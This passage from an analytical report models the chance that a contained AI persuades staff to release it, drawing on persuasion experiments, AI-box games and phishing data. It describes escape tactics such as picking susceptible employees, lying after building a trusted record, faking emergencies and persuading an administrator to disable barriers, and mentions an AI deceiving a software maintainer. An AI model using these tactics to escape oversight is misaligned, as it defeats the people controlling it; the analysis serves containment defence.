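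On the second issue, the AI argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and increased opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault left the human video blank, so Chen and colleagues instead used the effect of a campaign advertisement from an earlier study. After they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, that effect was 5.9 points. The chatbots carried out the task in every conversation, so their safety training did not prevent them from engaging in political persuasion.

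Hackenburg and colleagues provide the better comparison with humans, because a video that can't answer questions is a weaker opponent than a debater. The American study is more useful for showing how much persuasiveness varies between AI systems. On the tuition question, the four models' effects ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. An instruction to rely on information made three of the models slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. That counts against the idea that more facts always persuade more, and gives reason to doubt that limiting an AI's output would weaken every system equally. Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment that November, in which four models argued against whatever view each of 6,157 participants had stated. Over the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

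AI seems able to persuade people of false claims as well as change their political opinions, which are partly matters of taste. In three experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with the model GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to argue for the theory with some participants and against it with others. A version with its safety restrictions removed raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version produced very similar results. Participants also rated the AI more favourably when it promoted the conspiracy than when it argued against it, and their trust in AI increased more.

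The last result is the most worrying for containment, because a gatekeeper whom the AI has misled may leave the conversation liking and trusting it more. But Costello and colleagues picked people who were undecided about the theory, and an organisation would hope that its gatekeepers have made up their minds about whether to let the system out.

### From a changed mind to a broken rule

Neither the 48 percent nor the 20 points should be used as an estimate of p, because the participants only had to change an opinion. Many people hold opinions that they would never break a rule for, and a gatekeeper who becomes convinced that the AI deserves its freedom still has to disobey an instruction, probably leaving a record, and risk dismissal and perhaps a catastrophe.

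A simple model shows how large this gap might be. Suppose that staff members' willingness to release the AI follows a bell curve, and that people release it when their willingness exceeds some threshold. Suppose also that one conversation raises everybody's willingness by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary). If the threshold is one standard deviation above the average, the share of people over it rises from 16 percent to 31 percent. If the threshold is five standard deviations above the average, the share rises from about 0.3 in a million to 3.4 in a million. The persuasion is equally strong in both cases, but p is about 90,000 times higher with the lower threshold.

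The experiments measure the push a conversation gives, but none of the three studies measured the distance to the threshold, which depends on the job, the rule and the person. The model also shows why small improvements in persuasion deserve attention even where release is very unlikely. The push only doubled the share of people over the threshold in the first case, and multiplied it by twelve in the second. But real staff may not fit a bell curve. A few employees who already think the AI should be free would be close to the threshold or past it, and in a large workforce they could matter more than the average.

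Warning and training should lower p, but the experiments give little evidence of how much. Participants did not know whether they were talking with a human or an AI, while a gatekeeper does know. That knowledge alone may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. A gatekeeper can also know that the AI may be trying to get something forbidden, so a more relevant test would warn people of this and tell them to refuse. Prior knowledge of the issue seems to help a little, since the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed. But this compares the AI with human persuaders, so it does not show how strongly either group resisted.

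An AI that is very good at changing people's minds may be less good at getting them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which changes in attitude and behaviour were unrelated, and in which information-dense conversations did less to produce political action than other approaches. Their donation experiment suggests otherwise, although giving away part of a £1 windfall is easier than copying a model's parameters to an outside machine.

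The AI doesn't need to change anyone's mind to get a gatekeeper to do something that looks routine, such as approving one more request. For these acts, p could be higher than any experiment on opinions would suggest, and the right comparison is with ordinary carelessness and deception. The AI persuaders in these studies also argued openly for a stated position, whereas a system trying to get out could pretend to be a colleague or invent an emergency.

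The participants had signed up for paid surveys and agreed to have a conversation. Staff who are busy or suspicious may not give the AI fourteen minutes, which would lower p. But AI models may keep getting more persuasive. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier study in a similar setting, using the older model Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, whereas the 2025 models clearly beat the advertisements. An estimate of p for one system should therefore not be reused for later systems.

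### A range to carry forward

A single figure for p would be falsely precise. For a trained employee who would have to knowingly grant forbidden access, a defensible range is 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, with 1 in 10,000 as a middle value. These figures are judgements, and both ends of the range need justification.

The top of the range is based on the games with serious money at stake, in which the AI player won one time in five. An employee has advantages those gatekeepers lacked, such as being able to leave, ask a colleague or check a claim, and has much more to lose. If these advantages make the AI twenty times less likely to succeed, its chance falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 100. The factor of twenty is a guess. Someone who thinks a real AI's greater skill would cancel most of these advantages might use a factor of two, which gives 1 in 10.

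Lower values of p are plausible because people whose job is to refuse usually do. A commenter on the 2024 account compares the AI-box game to conversations between prisoners and guards, saying these happen a million times a day and the prisoners nearly always lose. Most of those conversations aren't escape attempts, so they can't be used to estimate p, but the comparison makes very small values seem less strange. Mythos 5's failed attempt to deceive a software maintainer in July 2026 doesn't narrow the estimate, since one failure is compatible with almost any value.

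Even a probability of one in a million assumes very reliable staff. Suppose that one employee in 10,000 already sympathises with the AI and would give way in one conversation out of ten. Then p for a randomly chosen employee is at least 1 in 100,000, however firm everyone else is. The bottom of the range therefore suits a small screened team better than a staff of thousands. For acts that people may perform without realising their significance, the whole range should probably be at least ten times higher.

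Carrying the three values separately through the later arithmetic is better than averaging them first. Somebody who thinks 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million equally likely has an average p of about 1 in 300, nearly all of which comes from the highest value. That average is correct for a single attempt, but it hides the person's uncertainty about whether the organisation has a serious problem or hardly any problem.

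An organisation can lower its upper bound on p by testing its own people. For example, it could mix unjustified access requests in with real ones and count how many are approved. If n independent tests produce no successes, then with 95 percent confidence p is below about 3/n for requests of that kind and persuasiveness. Twenty-nine such tests rule out 1 in 10, and about three hundred rule out 1 in 100. The test requests have to be as persuasive as the AI's would be, so an AI probably has to write them. Ruling out 1 in a million would take about three million tests, so any claim that p is lower than that has to rest on argument.

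## From one person to thousands

The easiest way to find the chance that somebody gives way is to work out the chance that everybody refuses. If one person gives way with chance p, that person refuses with chance 1 − p. Suppose a second person has the same p and the two are independent, so that knowing what one did is no help in predicting the other. Both then refuse with chance (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>, and N such people all refuse with chance (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The cumulative chance, meaning the chance of at least one success, is whatever remains:

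1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

Here p is 0.1 percent, which is the middle value for trained staff multiplied by ten to allow for acts whose significance people may not realise. If the AI has one conversation with each person and nobody interrupts it, the cumulative chance is 0.1 percent for one person, 9.5 percent for 100 people, 63 percent for 1,000 and 99.3 percent for 5,000.

When p is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e<sup>−Np</sup>, so the result depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of successes. For the 5,000 staff in the earlier table, Np is 0.5, so there is a 39 percent chance that at least one of them gives the AI some forbidden access. Doubling N has the same effect as doubling p, so a company that gives twice as many engineers the same access has to halve p to keep the risk the same.

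Even odds come when (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> equals one half, which happens at about 0.69/p people (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). For a p of 0.1 percent, that is 693 people. The three values of p suggested for trained employees give very different answers:

| p | Even odds at | Cumulative chance, 50 people | Cumulative chance, 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 people | 39.5% | over 99.99% |
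| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 people | 0.5% | 39% |
| 1 in a million | about 690,000 people | 0.005% | 0.5% |

Raising the number of people from 50 to 5,000 multiplies the expected number of successes by 100, but raising p from its lowest value to its highest multiplies it by 10,000. Not knowing p is therefore a bigger problem than not knowing the exact number of gatekeepers.

### Differences between people

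Real people don't all have the same p. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula for a language model that answers many queries, each with its own chance of producing a bad output. It works equally well for gatekeepers. The chance that everybody refuses is the product of their individual chances of refusing, so the cumulative chance is

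1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>N</sub>)

For a fixed list of people with a given average p, differences between them raise this number. Two people are enough to show why. If their average chance is a, and one of them is d above it and the other d below, both refuse with chance

(1 − a − d)(1 − a + d) = (1 − a)<sup>2</sup> − d<sup>2</sup>

The chance that neither person succeeds is lower by d<sup>2</sup> than it would be if their chances were equal, so the chance of at least one success is higher by d<sup>2</sup>. The same step works on a longer list, because moving any two people's chances further apart without changing their sum always makes it less likely that nobody succeeds. *The Poisson Binomial Distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) reviews a more general theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. For a given average chance, the number of successes varies most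 when everybody has the same chance. Differences between people make extreme results rarer, including the result of no successes that an organisation may be hoping for.

Differences in p between people usually have a small effect on the cumulative chance, and the effect is large only if somebody is close to certain to help the AI. Among 1,000 identical people with a p of 0.1 percent, the cumulative chance is 63 percent. If ten of them have a p of 10 percent and the other 990 would never give way, the average p is the same and the cumulative chance rises only to 65 percent. If one person is certain to give way and nobody else ever would, the average is still the same, but the cumulative chance is 100 percent.

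Differences between people don't matter if the AI talks with strangers who arrive at random from a huge population. Each stranger's chance is then the population average, and the simple formula holds. The correction applies to an organisation's own staff, because they are a fixed group.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) suggests that employees of the same company can differ in how easily they are deceived. Phishing messages try to trick people into opening a harmful link or handing over a password. Over 15 months, a company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, who clicked on 5.67 percent of them. If every email had had the same independent chance of success, about 37 percent of the employees would have clicked at least once and 7 percent at least twice. Instead, 32 percent clicked at least once and nearly 10 percent at least twice, so the clicks were concentrated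 in fewer people than chance would predict. The experiment itself caused some of this, because the company added warnings to some people's emails and not to others'. But employees aged 18 and 19 were also more likely to click than other age groups, and employees who mostly worked in one specialised program were more likely to click than their colleagues.

### Choosing whom to approach

An AI that can tell which people are susceptible gains far more than the two percentage points in the example above. Its chance of success is about 1 percent if it talks with ten of the 1,000 people at random, but 65 percent if it talks with only the ten susceptible people.

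The AI's judgement doesn't have to be very good. Suppose it correctly picks out eight of the ten and wrongly picks out 50 of the other 990. Approaching all 58 gives it a 57 percent chance of success, compared with about 6 percent for 58 people chosen at random. Choosing targets helps when the AI can have only a limited number of conversations before somebody stops it, but adds nothing to the final chance if it can approach everyone.

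Fraudsters have the same difficulty. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley writes that they waste effort on everyone who looks promising but never pays. When potential victims become ten times rarer, the number a fraudster can find may fall a thousandfold. Herley argues that scammers say they are from Nigeria because an absurd story saves them work, since only the most gullible people reply.

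The thousandfold fall depends on each approach taking the fraudster some money or effort. An AI that already works with the staff all day needs almost no extra effort to start another conversation, and it can learn about people while doing its ordinary job. Staff who believe the system ought to be free may tell it so. But a single report from someone it approaches can end the AI's whole attempt, so a cautious AI might approach very few people. Limiting what a contained system remembers about individual employees would make it harder for the system to pick the right people.

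### When people fail together

The calculation so far assumes that people give way independently of one another, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the staff's training has a gap that the AI can exploit, and that p is 1 percent for everybody if the gap exists and zero otherwise. The average p is still 0.1 percent, so one randomly chosen person is as risky as before. But the chance that at least one of 1,000 people gives way is now 10 percent instead of 63 percent, because somebody almost certainly will if the gap exists and nobody will if it doesn't. Adding another 4,000 people makes no noticeable difference to that figure.

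The expected number of successes among the 1,000 people is one in both situations. But with a shared weakness, there are no successes nine times out of ten and about ten successes the rest of the time. The AI needs only one success, so the extra ones don't help it.

A smoother model lets the shared p take any value between 0 and 1. The usual choice is a beta distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). If everybody shares one p that follows such a curve, the number of successes has what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. The chance of at least one success among N people is

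1 − Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The formula looks worse than it is. It is equivalent to saying that after i refusals, the next person gives way with chance α/(α + β + i). With α at 0.1 and β at 99.9, the first person's chance is 0.1 percent, but after 900 refusals the next person's is only 0.01 percent. Nobody has become more careful. Each refusal is evidence that the p they all share is low.

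| People | Independent, p = 0.1% | 10% chance that p is 1% for all | Beta-binomial, 0.1 and 99.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 21% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 10% | 33% |

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to do something it is trained to refuse. Here people attack the AI, and all attempts at the same harmful request have the same chance of success. From 100 attempts per request, the paper's method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The success rate of a single attempt can be misleading, because one jailbreak method did worse than another against GPT-4.1-mini on the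 first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. Two organisations with the same average p could likewise face very different risks once the AI has talked with everyone.

Uncertainty about p has the same mathematical effect as a shared weakness. If somebody thinks the three values of p are equally likely for a whole staff of 1,000 people, the right method is to work out the cumulative chance of release for each value and then average the results, which gives 37 percent. Most of that comes from the possibility that p is 1 in 100. Averaging the values of p first, which gives about 1 in 300, and putting that into the simple formula would wrongly give 97 percent.

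### What makes failures shared or separate

Gatekeepers who take the same training can fail together, since a trick the course doesn't mention may be new to all of them. A badly written rule or a confusing approval form would have the same effect. So would a deadline that leaves everyone tired in the same week, or an event that changes the whole staff's view of the AI, such as news that it had found a cure for a disease.

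The content of the approach can also be a shared cause. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied ten simulated phishing emails that a healthcare organisation sent to more than 19,500 employees over eight months in 2023. The least effective emails got clicks from 1 or 2 percent of recipients and the most effective from over 30 percent. Training reduced the average failure rate by 2 percent. An AI that finds an unusually effective approach could therefore raise p for most of the staff at once, and training like theirs would do little to prevent it.

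Failures are more independent when people have different jobs, managers and permissions, and when their reasons for giving way are personal, such as a grudge or a sick relative. They are also more independent when the AI varies its approach. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that today's mass cyberattacks on a given target typically all fail or all succeed because they repeat the same technique. Lohn worries that AI could make each attempt different. Similarly, a system that gives 5,000 people the same speech tests one weakness 5,000 times, while one that adapts to each listener comes closer to having 5,000 independent chances. If it can also learn from its failures, p rises over time, and the simple formula may understate the risk.

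Current AI systems routinely adapt to the person they are talking with, so shared failures seem to protect less against them than against a recorded message. A partly shared model, like the one in the last column of the table, is probably closer to the truth than either extreme.

A shared weakness is still undesirable. It lowers the cumulative chance only compared with independent people with the same average p, and a gap in everybody's training may well raise that average. It also makes many people fail at once, which is especially bad for any safeguard that relies on a second person to catch the first one's mistake.

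### Weakest links

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, which benefit a whole community no matter who provides them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the community sometimes gets only the smallest contribution, which he called the weakest-link rule, and sometimes only the largest, which he called the best-shot rule. Economists had usually assumed that it gets the sum of its members' contributions.

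The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer security. If a city's wall is only as good as its lowest point, the city's safety depends on whoever built that part. Building takes effort, so nobody has a reason to build higher than the person who cares least. In Varian's model, adding people makes such a system less reliable if they differ in how hard they find it to take care, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds it unusually hard. If everybody is identical, the number of people makes no difference.

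That last result differs from the cumulative formula's because Varian's model has a single chance that the whole system fails, which depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. In the cumulative formula, each person has a separate chance of giving way, so 5,000 people are far riskier than one even if they are all equally careful. Varian's identical people are the extreme case of a shared weakness, in which they all resist or all give way.

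In the weakest-link model, unlike in the formula, p may depend on N. An engineer who knows that 400 colleagues could make the same mistake may see little point in being the most careful of them. On this view, a large staff is riskier partly because its members take less care. Varian's remedy is to set a standard of due care and hold people liable if they fall below it. Simply making somebody pay for every failure doesn't, in general, produce the right amount of effort when security depends on the weakest link.

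Most internet users appear to go unharmed each year, which is a good empirical objection to weakest-link reasoning. If one careless habit were enough, nearly all of them should be victims by now. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) attributes the lack of harm to the cost of attacking. An attack on a large number of people has to be profitable on average, and many attacks that would work on somebody are not. For example, some people use their dog's name as their bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

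The objection applies less strongly to an AI inside a company, because the AI may learn such details without extra effort and needs only one success rather than a profit on each attempt. But the objection does show that a weak person somewhere is a risk only if the AI reaches that person with the right approach before anybody stops it.

### When one success is enough

If the AI "needs only one success", release is nearly certain when the expected number of successes is well above one, people's responses are largely independent, and the attempts continue after the first refusals. Three expected successes give a 95 percent chance of at least one, and five give more than 99 percent. A staff of 5,000 with a p of 1 in 1,000 gives five expected successes.

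Even though the AI needs only one person to release it, release isn't likely when Np is small. With fifty people and a p of 1 in 10,000, the AI has a 0.5 percent chance. Release also isn't likely when everybody's refusal depends on the same safeguard and that safeguard is probably sound, as in the example of the training gap.

A chance above zero on every attempt makes eventual success certain only if the chances don't shrink too quickly. Suppose p starts at 0.1 percent and halves after every hundred people because the staff become warier. The expected number of successes then never exceeds 0.2, and the chance of at least one success never rises above about 18 percent, even if the AI talks with people forever.

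An organisation can also keep Np small with technical barriers that the AI must still get past after somebody gives in. By Lohn's formula, if n barriers fail independently, each with the same probability, the probability that they all fail is that probability raised to the power n. In Lohn's example, ten weak barriers that each fail 43 percent of the time keep the chance that any of five attackers succeeds to about 0.1 percent. By the same formula, keeping it there for 5,000 attackers takes only eight or nine more barriers. This is encouraging, but the independence of the barriers matters as much as the independence of the people. If one administrator can switch off all the barriers, the AI can get past them by persuading that administrator.

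### What a clean test record can establish

The rule that n clean tests put p below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence, is an approximation. The exact limit is the highest p that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time. It satisfies (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm. The approximation is good for more than about 30 tests.

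For the cumulative chance to stay within 1 percent across 5,000 independent people, p must be no higher than about 2 in a million. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 1.5 million tests without a failure, or 300 for every member of staff. At one test per person per working day, that would take more than a year, and the staff would have noticed they were being tested long before the end. Even a team of 50 would need about 15,000 tests without a failure to meet the same standard.

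The same conclusion holds even if p varies from person to person. Suppose the organisation tests all 5,000 people once and nobody fails. If the chance of at least one failure in such a round were 95 percent, a round with no failures would still happen one time in twenty. So the result shows only that the chance is probably below 95 percent. Showing that it is probably below 1 percent would take about 300 rounds with no failures.

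These figures also assume that the tests are as hard as the real situation and that they catch every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A test that counts only completed releases will miss an employee who has agreed to help but hasn't acted yet.

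Rare circumstances are harder still to test for. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 happens in circumstances that would make anybody give way, such as a convincing false emergency. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the chance that m tests all miss a rare case of this kind and that N real uses then meet it. If ε is how often the case comes up, that chance is

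(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup> [1 − (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>]

With 300 tests and 5,000 real conversations, there is a 79 percent chance that the organisation would see a perfect test record and then a release.

AI developers have a similar problem because they test their models on far fewer inputs than the models receive in use. Jones and colleagues measure each test query's chance of producing a particular bad output, take the ten highest chances and extend the trend to larger numbers of queries. Using 900 queries, they forecast the highest chance among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86 percent of their tests on misuse. They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because many small chances add up.

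The method has limits that matter for containment. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, and didn't study attackers who adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. The method is even harder to use on people, because nobody can ask an employee the same question a thousand times and have them forget it each time. An organisation could instead record how far each person went before refusing, which would reveal more than recording only that they passed.

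Other methods make the rare failure more common, then correct the estimate for that change. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a copy of a model so that it produces the unwanted output much more often. They then weight each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. For one group of events with chances between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as sampling from the original model directly. They tested it only on two small models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar approach, sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model to estimate how often the normal version gives harmful answers.

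Neither method can measure p, because nobody can make an altered copy of an employee. They might, however, estimate how often a model tries to bring about its release, which affects how many people it approaches. At a billion conversations a day, a model that tried in one in a billion conversations would make about one attempt a day, nearly always on a user with no access to give.

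## Repeated conversations with the same person

An AI that makes one attempt a day can spend a hundred days on a hundred different people or on one person. The choice affects its chance of success, because a hundred refusals by one person may all have the same cause, which is that this person doesn't give way. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the choice would make no difference.

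Suppose that only 1 percent of people can be persuaded, and that each attempt on one of them has a 10 percent chance of success. An attempt on a randomly chosen person then has a 0.1 percent chance of success. The formula for many people gives a 9.5 percent chance of at least one success from one attempt on each of 100 people. A hundred attempts on one randomly chosen person have only about a 1 percent chance of success, because they will almost certainly work if that person is persuadable, but 99 percent of people are not.

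More generally, let s be the share of people who can be persuaded and q the chance that one attempt on such a person works. If the AI makes m attempts on each of N people, the cumulative chance is

1 − (1 − s[1 − (1 − q)<sup>m</sup>])<sup>N</sup>

As m grows, this rises towards a limit of 1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>, the chance that the group includes anyone persuadable. With the same figures, a team of 50 has a 5 percent chance of a release after one attempt on each member, 28 percent after ten and 39 percent after a hundred. For a staff of 1,000, the chance is 63 percent after the first round. Repeated attempts therefore help the AI most against a small team, the arrangement that early writers on containment thought safest.

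Real employees don't divide neatly into those who can be persuaded and those who can't. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a research university ran on 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0 percent of the time, but people who hadn't clicked still fell for the next one 9.3 percent of the time. Much of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After allowing for those differences, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click in itself raises the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. If the lower figure is right, lasting differences would explain 85 to 90 percent of the apparent effect.

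In an eight-month phishing study at UC San Diego Health, Ho and colleagues report that 9.7 percent of employees clicked in the first month and 56 percent had clicked at least once by the eighth. About 26 percent had clicked at least twice and 9.8 percent at least three times. One person clicked every time. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for a given email, and each click had been independent of the last, the click rates for the ten emails imply that roughly 65 percent would have clicked at least once and 5 or 6 percent at least three times. So the clicks were only slightly concentrated in some people. For acts that look routine, going back to the same person seems to work nearly as well as finding a new one. Knowingly breaking a containment rule probably depends more on character, which would make it more like the 1 percent example.

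### How time could help the AI

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early argument that a confined AI would get out given enough time. He was replying to Eric Drexler, who thought physical confinement or built-in rules would let people use superhuman machines safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years, he says, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring freedom.

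The years in Vinge's argument are measured in the AI's time. At a million times human speed, a year of thinking takes about 32 seconds, so the gatekeepers might notice only a few minutes passing. Vinge expected such a machine to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. His argument is therefore about how well the AI can prepare each attempt, which affects p and not m. A gatekeeper who takes one minute to reply gives this AI almost two years to plan its next message. But the AI learns nothing new about the gatekeeper in that time, and planning without new information must bring diminishing returns at some point.

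In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper who lost to a housemate in 2024 points out that the game took "only" four hours and asks readers to imagine it as an eight-hour shift every day. A working year of such shifts comes to about 2,000 hours, or 500 games. The player adds that the housemate knew them well, but that an AI could know them just as well if it read their private chats with friends. This is a guess by someone who had been certain of winning and was wrong, so it deserves some caution. A guard would also have time between shifts to go home, sleep and talk to other people.

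A little evidence suggests that knowing the person helps. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) tests AI persuaders by having another AI model score their dialogues. The persuaders did significantly better when they could see the other party's full profile. Stronger models also kept gaining over six turns of debate, while weaker ones levelled off earlier. But the scores don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and six turns are far fewer than a year of conversations would contain.

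Studies that follow chatbot users for weeks give mixed results on whether people become attached. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews several of them. In one, people who had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks liked it less as time went on and told it less about themselves. In another, active users grew more attached over five weeks but no more dependent. In the randomised trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it at the end. The researchers didn't control how much anybody trusted it, so the dependence may have come first. Some participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, came to depend on a chatbot for advice after it had repeatedly supported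 them.

Most of these people used a chatbot for company, and none of them was guarding it. An engineer is more likely to depend on an AI because the work has become hard to do without it. None of these studies measured that kind of dependence, which might matter more.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on earned trust. Psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the third experiment, with 420 participants, some students talked with an AI that argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and others with one that argued for the wrong answer each time. In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued against an answer that the student had got right and was, on average, 95 percent sure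 of.

When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI talked 67 percent of them out of a correct answer if it had an honest record and 21 percent if it had been wrong four times. Without that feedback, the honest record gave no advantage. The AI succeeded with 38 percent of students after an honest record and 48 percent after a dishonest one, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between 67 and 38 percent suggests that a lie works much better after people have confirmed that the AI told the truth before.

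This makes containment harder, because a useful AI will build up this kind of record as its users check its work and find that it's usually right. None of those honest conversations is an attempt. If an AI behaves well for three years and then asks for something forbidden, m is only one, but the long wait has increased p, and the gatekeeper has had no failed attempts to learn from.

Time could also help the AI if the effects of separate conversations add up. In the earlier model of a gatekeeper's willingness, one conversation moved everybody half a standard deviation towards a threshold five standard deviations away, and 3.4 people in a million crossed it. Suppose a fraction f of the accumulated shift remains at the next conversation. After many conversations, the total shift approaches 0.5/(1 − f) standard deviations. If half remains each time, the total is one standard deviation, and about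 32 people in a million cross the threshold. If nine tenths remains, the total is five, and half the staff cross it.

Nobody has measured f for anything like release. The opinion changes in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had mostly faded after five to ten months, but when somebody works with an AI every day, there is little time for fading between conversations. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found more lasting effects. People who had talked with a chatbot that reasoned from moral duties had moved partly back by the follow-up but were still well above their starting point, and those whose chatbot reasoned from consequences showed no significant fading. Repetition may also slow the fading. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, report 28 percent slower recovery after three or more manipulative exchanges, though they had only 120 participants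 and used their own index. The pushes probably don't add up as neatly as in the model, since somebody who has heard an argument nine times is unlikely to be moved much by the tenth.

### When people become harder to persuade

The clearest sign that people can learn to resist an AI comes from a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The first study had 1,242 participants, of whom 888 answered ten questions with two possible answers each and earned money for being right. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of the remaining 354 participants, who earned money for each answer they persuaded someone to choose. The study randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question.

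Claude got the answer it argued for 67.5 percent of the time, and the human persuaders did so 59.9 percent of the time. Claude started about 13 percentage points above the humans on the first question but lost about one point with each further question, which left it about four points ahead by the tenth. The humans' success rate did not change. In a second study, the model DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points above the humans from the first study and lost about 0.8 points per question.

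Getting caught arguing for wrong answers seems to have caused much of the decline. Claude's success fell by about 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not clearly fall when it argued for right ones. Liu and colleagues also looked at people who stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. After such an experience, overall compliance, counting both right and wrong answers, dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 percent with Claude and from 67.0 to 57.4 percent with DeepSeek. With human persuaders it barely changed, from 60.0 to 59.1 percent.

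People who saw through one false argument were then warier of everything else the AI told them, which is encouraging. But this analysis was exploratory, and these people may have been better informed or more sceptical to begin with. The quiz also had only ten questions, with no later follow-up. The AI persuaders had to argue for a wrong answer about half the time, which gave people many chances to catch them. An AI that was free to choose when to lie could do so much less often.

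Both models are old by late 2026. The newer work by Jones and colleagues is less encouraging, although their first experiment used GPT-4.5, which is also no longer current. When students learned the right answers, the success rate of an AI that was always wrong fell from 56 to 35 percent over the first four conversations, on questions where it disagreed with them. On a final question they were unsure about, it still persuaded 61 percent. In the second experiment, where students never learned the right answers, the AI's record made no difference on the final question. It persuaded 89 percent of students after four wrong answers and 90 percent after four right ones. Students who got feedback noticed that the AI was often wrong, but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

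The difficulty of the questions may explain why people in one study learned without feedback and those in the other didn't. Participants who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right, so they knew enough to catch some of the lies. The students got 49 percent right before talking with the AI, no better than guessing. A gatekeeper is probably more like the quiz takers when the AI makes a claim about the gatekeeper's daily work, and more like the students when it explains a security flaw that only it understands.

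Security training gives little reason to expect that employees learn well from their own failures. In the university data, people who clicked on a phishing email immediately saw a page of advice, yet Hydari and colleagues found that clicking made them slightly more likely to click next time. The increase was about 4 points when the next email used none of the same persuasive cues and 11 when it used all of them. An AI that has got a small favour from someone would therefore have good reason to ask again in the same way. The increase almost disappeared when the advice page combined an emotional appeal with a clear request to report phishing emails.

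Older evidence is more hopeful. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covered more than 2.9 million simulated emails at six hospitals, and employees had lower odds of clicking after repeated campaigns. Ho and colleagues warn that click rates can fall just because later emails are less convincing, so they measured the small benefit of training against an untrained group. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, so many people hardly saw the lesson. Those who completed an interactive version were 19 percent less likely to click later, but this may be because conscientious people were more likely to complete it.

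### Constant, falling and rising chances

Small changes in p from one attempt to the next make a very large difference over years. Suppose the AI makes one attempt on the same gatekeeper every working day for five years, or 1,250 attempts.

| Chance per attempt | Cumulative chance after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 22% | 71% |
| Starts at 0.1% and shrinks by a tenth each time | 1% | 1% |
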